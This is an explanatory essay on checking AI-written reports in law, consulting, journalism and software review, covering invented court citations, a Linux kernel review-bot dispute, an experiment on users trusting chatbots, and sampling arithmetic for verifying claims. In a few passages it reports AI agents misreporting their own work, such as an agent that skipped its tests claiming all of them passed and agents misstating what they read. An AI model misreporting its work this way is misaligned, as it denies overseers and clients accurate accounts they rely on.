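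Walsh reports that the researchers advise checking facts outside the chat and using separate "judge agents" to criticise a model's output. Questioning the model again in a new conversation is better than repeatedly objecting in the same one, because the earlier answer is no longer in the input. A neutral question such as "Which brand has the strongest sales growth?" also reveals less of the user's doubt than "Are you sure?"

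### Ranking claims for checking

If a model gives different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, that is a good reason to check the claim early. Low token probabilities are another, especially for names, dates and amounts, where Pawar and colleagues found them informative. A model's stated confidence deserves weight only if someone has compared its past confidence figures with how often it was right on similar work.

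Suppose a report contains 100 claims, ten of them false, and a detector that ranks claims moderately well flags four of the false claims and, by mistake, nine of the 90 true ones. Checking those 13 claims finds four errors, while checking 13 chosen at random would find one or two. But six of the 87 unflagged claims are also false, so the reader still can't accept those 87 without checking.

The signals have a more basic limit for claims about work. Suppose one agent runs 48 tests and they all pass, while another skips them. Both could end with "All 48 tests passed" with high probability, ten times out of ten. Repeating the question in the same conversation doesn't help, because the earlier claim is part of the input each time. In a new conversation without the transcript, the model can only guess. If it has the transcript, its confidence may reflect what happened, but then the reader can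 look for the test run there directly.

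## Relying on AI-written reports in professional work

A consultant who sends a client an AI-written report, or a lawyer who files an AI-drafted brief, vouches for the claims in it. The client or judge rarely sees the AI transcript and assumes that someone has checked the claims. In several recent cases nobody had, and the people who signed the work were held responsible.

### A refunded report and a false quotation

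In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to partly refund the Australian government for an A$440,000 report that contained several errors. Deloitte admitted it had used generative AI to help produce the report. A new version, dated 26 September, corrected citations and reference list entries and amended the summary of a court case. It included a note that the changes "in no way impact or affect the substantive content, findings and recommendations". Simon Willison, a programmer who collects such cases on his weblog, quotes the news story and the correction.

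That may be true, and it may also be true of the NeurIPS papers with invented references. But a client can confirm it only by tracing each finding back to its evidence, and the wrong citations made that harder.

In May 2026 the *New York Times* corrected an article that had attributed a remark to Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian Conservative leader. The remark was an AI tool's summary of his views, which the tool had presented as a quotation. According to the editors' note, "The reporter should have checked the accuracy of what the A.I. tool returned." The corrected article quotes a speech from April, in which Poilievre did not call politicians who change parties turncoats. Even a fair summary becomes a false claim when it is put in quotation marks, because readers will assume the person used those exact words. Searching the text of the speech for the quotation would have exposed the error.

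AI-written medical notes carry a similar risk. An Ontario audit found that AI note-taking tools intended for doctors had produced incorrect, incomplete or hallucinated information during a government purchasing process, according to a CBC news item reposted on home.social's *#aihallucinations* page. A consultation often leaves no other record, so a doctor who uses such a tool has to check the note while they still remember what the patient said.

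### Invented authorities in court

The fullest record of unchecked AI output comes from the courts, because judges explain in writing what went wrong. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database compiled by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin, lists decisions from many countries that deal with material a model made up, usually citations of earlier cases. It listed 116 when Willison first wrote about it in May 2025. By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill (2026).

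The total can't show whether the problem is getting worse, because it only grows and people can report old cases late. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) gives 574 American cases for the first half of 2026, more than the 526 for all of 2025. But *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Both reports can be right if the first quarter was unusually bad. The number may have fallen because lawyers started to check more carefully, or because the latest cases haven't reached the database yet. The total also can't include invented citations that nobody noticed.

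Legal Reader also describes an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors in court documents. The last column shows how a reader could find each kind of error.

| Error | Share | Check that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| The cited case does not exist | 53% | Looking up the case |
| The case is real but the description is wrong | 26% | Reading the decision |
| The quotation is not in the decision | 20% | Searching the decision for the words |

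Checking only that each cited case exists would miss nearly half of these errors. In 60% of the American cases, the person responsible had no lawyer. They may not have known that a chatbot can invent a case, but lawyers have little excuse for not knowing.

The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk found invented quotations in the first draft of a lawyer's brief. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and then filed the new version without reading it through. The judge found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them, fined the lawyer US$1,000 and ordered a three-hour course on using AI. The clerk's check had worked, but the lawyer treated the errors as isolated mistakes to fix rather than as evidence that the whole draft was unreliable.

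Lawyers can also encounter invented cases without using a chatbot. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a *Guardian* report about a senior Crown prosecutor who cited a nonexistent case to the English High Court. The newspaper understands that the reference came from an AI-generated answer to an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory". Banning chatbots in an office but allowing ordinary web searches would not prevent this problem.

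Judges and their staff make the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) summarises a ruling of 22 October 2026 by the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court. A district court in Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law on teaching about diversity, in an order that cited a nonexistent decision, invented passages of the law and attributed statements to fictitious people. The district court said that a law clerk had used an AI tool, and it called the errors "clerical". The appeals court cancelled the later injunction and reassigned the case to another judge. A state judge in Oklahoma separately admitted that an order drafted with help from ChatGPT had cited two cases that did not exist.

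### Who is answerable

Professionals are responsible for errors in the work they submit, whichever tool produced them. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (June 2025), the English High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. In one of the two cases before the court, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist, and the solicitor had taken them from the client. Penalties range from a public reprimand to contempt of court proceedings.

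In the United States, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024) applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. Lawyers must understand the limits of the tools they use, supervise staff who use them and avoid making false statements to a court. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is only guidance, but courts are adding binding rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a new state rule that requires verification that authorities in filings "exist and are accurately cited". The output of specialist software also needs checking. The same article cites research that found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that look up documents before answering.

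A company that publishes AI output under its own name may also be liable for mistakes in it. Willison quotes Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on a German ruling that held Google liable for errors in its AI Overviews. They argue that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, since a company would be liable for the same mistakes by human writers. Otherwise, they add, companies would have an incentive to replace people with software to escape responsibility.

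### A review that no person made

Software engineers had a similar argument in May 2026 about who can say that work has passed review. Programmers who propose a change, or patch, to the Linux kernel send it to a public mailing list, where others examine it. A reviewer who is satisfied replies with a "Reviewed-by" line giving their name, which becomes part of the kernel's permanent history. An AI review bot called Sashiko began adding this line to patches when it found no problems.

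Kozlowski (2026) objected in *Stop false review statements* that a tool cannot make such a statement. The kernel's rules call the line a reviewer's "statement of opinion", and the reviewer's declaration begins with "I". Another developer, Guenter Roeck, replied that no rule explicitly excluded bots. Konstantin Ryabitsev gave a more practical reason for excluding them, saying that the line is a "binding responsibility" for the change. When someone later finds a fault, the kernel's tools send messages to the people named on the patch, and there may be nobody at a bot's address who can answer.

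Sashiko's developer, Roman Gushchin, said the practice was meant to show maintainers, who decide which patches to accept, that the review had finished. He paused it and agreed to Greg Kroah-Hartman's suggestion of an ordinary sentence with a link to the result. Kroah-Hartman had no objection to a similar line, "Reported-by", which the kernel already uses for problems that tools find. The distinction is sensible because a person can check the code for a reported fault, but a report of no faults leaves nothing specific to check.

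The argument was not about whether AI review is useful. Roeck said Sashiko had found many real bugs, some in patches that people had already approved, and that he trusted it more than human reviewers. Kozlowski estimated that 80–90% of its findings were false alarms, while Roeck estimated that 80–90% were correct. They work on different parts of the kernel, and neither gave a count. Both estimates cover only the faults Sashiko reports. Neither estimated how many faults it misses, and the value of a clean review depends on that number.

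When developers of ext4, a Linux file system, first tried the bot, its reviews went only to each patch's author and the maintainer. According to Theodore Tso, the developers found the rate of false alarms acceptable and then decided to have the reviews sent to their whole mailing list.

### How readers treat a confident answer

Rules that hold a person responsible for AI output work only if that person examines it, but people often accept a model's answer without much thought. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) calls this "cognitive surrender" and tests it in three experiments with a total of 1,372 participants.

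Each participant answered seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

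In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had access to the chatbot. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether motivation helps. About half of the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. The table shows the share of puzzles that participants answered correctly.

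| Experiment | Without the chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, with pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The 79.8% figure overstates how much the chatbot misled people. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves, so some participants would have given them anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, but it is an average over everyone with access, including people who ignored the chatbot. If the chatbot had no effect on those people, accuracy fell by about 27 percentage points among those who consulted it.

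People with the chatbot were also more confident, averaging 77.0% compared with 65.3% for those without it, although about half of its answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose. When a colleague says a report "looks right", they may therefore be responding more to its fluency than to its accuracy.

Pay and feedback improved people's checking. Participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, up from 20.0%. But they still solved only 45.5% of the puzzles correctly when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% without a chatbot. The experiment combined pay and feedback, so it can't show which one helped. Most professionals have good reason to be right but seldom learn within seconds that they were wrong, so they may not benefit as much. Time limits had the opposite effect. The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants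 30 seconds per puzzle. When the chatbot was wrong, its regular users solved 12.1% of the puzzles correctly with the limit and 20.4% without it.

The participants were not professionals working in their own field, and each puzzle took only a moment. An accountant might be harder to fool about accounts, but might also have 200 pages to read by the evening. Shaw and Nave add that it can be reasonable to follow a system that is usually right. The results are a good reason to list the checks before reading the AI's answer, and to assign them to someone who has time to do them.

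### How many claims to check

A long report may contain more claims than anyone can check, so a reader has to choose. Random checks can show roughly how many of the claims are false. If a share f of the claims is false, the formula given earlier for rerunning benchmark results leads to the number of checks, n, that has a 95% chance of finding at least one:

> 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ ≥ 0.95, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f)

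| Share of claims that are false | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Chance that 20 checks find one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 88% |
| 5% | 59 | 64% |
| 2% | 149 | 33% |
| 1% | 299 | 18% |

These numbers hardly depend on the length of the report. A sample of 59 is about as informative for 3,000 claims as for 30,000. The sample has to be random, however, because errors often cluster. If an agent skipped one folder, all the false claims may be in one chapter, and someone who checked only the first ten pages could miss them.

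The same formula gives an upper limit on the share of false claims when the checks find no errors. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small f the logarithm of 1 − f is close to −f. So if n random checks find no errors, it is reasonable to conclude with 95% confidence that no more than about 3/n of the claims are false. After 300 clean checks the limit is 1%. After 60 it is 5%, so 60 clean checks aren't enough to conclude that the report contains no errors.

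The calculation assumes that the checker recognises every false claim in the sample. If the checker misses one in five, finding at least one error in a report with 5% false claims takes 74 checks instead of 59. The checks also cover only what the report states. Willison points out that references in the output of AI research tools help a reader catch most invented claims, but not important facts that the tool left out.

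If a sample turns up a false claim, correcting that claim is not enough. One error in 59 checks suggests that about 2% of the remaining claims are also false, and the share could be as high as 8%. The reader should first check claims from the same source or step of the work, then either check the rest or send the report back.

Every claim that the decision depends on needs a full check, because a sample can miss it. If a report has 120 claims and its recommendation depends on one that is false, a random sample of 60 has only a 50% chance of including that claim, and the accuracy of the other 119 doesn't make the recommendation any safer. To find the claims that matter, a reader can ask whether the decision would change if each one were false. In a court filing, every authority needs a full check, because the duty in *Ayinde* has no exception for minor ones.

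Sampling is more useful when there is a lot of similar work to check. Formal Opinion 512 gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts. If the lawyer has already checked the tool's summaries against a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate, the opinion doesn't necessarily require a manual review of every contract. This is reasonable as long as the new contracts resemble the tested ones and the tool hasn't changed.

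### A model reliance statement

Readers of a finished report can't tell which claims someone has checked unless the report marks them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes a standard structure for audits of AI companies that also suits smaller jobs. An audit report would state its scope, its conclusions and the reasons for them, and how much confidence the conclusions deserve. It would also list the conditions under which the conclusions remain valid, because a change to an AI system can make a correct finding out of date within days.

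The following statement is an invented example for a report on a company's suppliers:

> An AI agent reviewed 46 supplier contracts and drafted this report. Its transcript shows that it opened all 46 files, but not how carefully it read them. The report makes 120 factual claims. Our recommendation depends on 20 of them, which J. Morgan compared with the signed contracts. One gave the wrong notice period. We corrected it, and the recommendation did not change. J. Morgan also checked 60 of the other 100 claims, chosen at random, and found no errors. Nobody checked the remaining 40 claims, or whether the contracts contain important terms that the report leaves out. These checks apply to the contracts in force on 31 October 2026. A. Osei approved the report and will answer questions about it.

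The first paragraph has to come from the transcript, because agents often misstate what they have read, as OverclaimBench showed. The second includes a person, a method and a source of comparison, all of which would be missing from a phrase such as "reviewed by our team". A general warning that "AI may make mistakes" would give the reader no information about this report.

The third paragraph is the one that writers will be most tempted to omit, but a client needs it to decide what else to check. The figures also let the client estimate the remaining risk. If four of the 100 less important claims were false, the chance that all four would be among the 40 unchecked ones is

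> 40/100 × 39/99 × 38/98 × 37/97 ≈ 2.3%

For three false claims, the chance is 6.1%, so the client can be 95% confident that no more than three of the 40 are false. The simpler 3/n rule gives a more cautious limit of five in 100 because it does not account for the sample covering most of the claims.

A reliance statement doesn't transfer responsibility to the reader. A lawyer can't file authorities with a note that nobody has checked them. But a client who commissioned a quick first survey may accept many unchecked claims, provided the statement makes this clear.

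### Whether checking cancels the time saved

Whether using AI still saves time after checking on this scale depends on how long the checks take compared with doing the work. Suppose the supplier report would take a person 24 hours to write. With an agent, instructing it and editing the draft take 3 hours. Checking the 20 important claims at 12 minutes each and the 60 sampled ones at 4 minutes each adds 8 hours. The total is 11 hours, a saving of 13.

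Checking the other 40 claims would add 2 hours and 40 minutes and still leave a saving of more than 10 hours. For a report this short, a careful firm might as well check everything. Sampling saves much more time on longer reports. At 4 minutes each, 3,000 claims would take 200 hours to check, but a sample of 60 would still take 4 hours.

Claims are quick to check when each comes with its evidence, such as a page number or the output of a test, so it helps to ask the agent for this evidence at the start. But some checks require doing the work the agent was supposed to do, such as following every step of a mathematical proof to confirm that it is valid. The professional then has to either do that work or deliver the result marked as unchecked.

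Skipping the checks may also just pass the work to someone else. In a January 2026 ruling quoted by The Straits Times, Judge Linda Kevins of New York's Supreme Court warned that false citations waste the court's and the opposing party's time and money. The fines don't come close to reflecting that waste. Legal Reader puts the recorded total for AI errors at just over $1.15 million, or roughly $1,000 for each American case it counts from 2025 and the first half of 2026. In the Louisiana case, the judge had to find the false quotations. Checking them before filing might well have taken the lawyer less time than the three-hour course.
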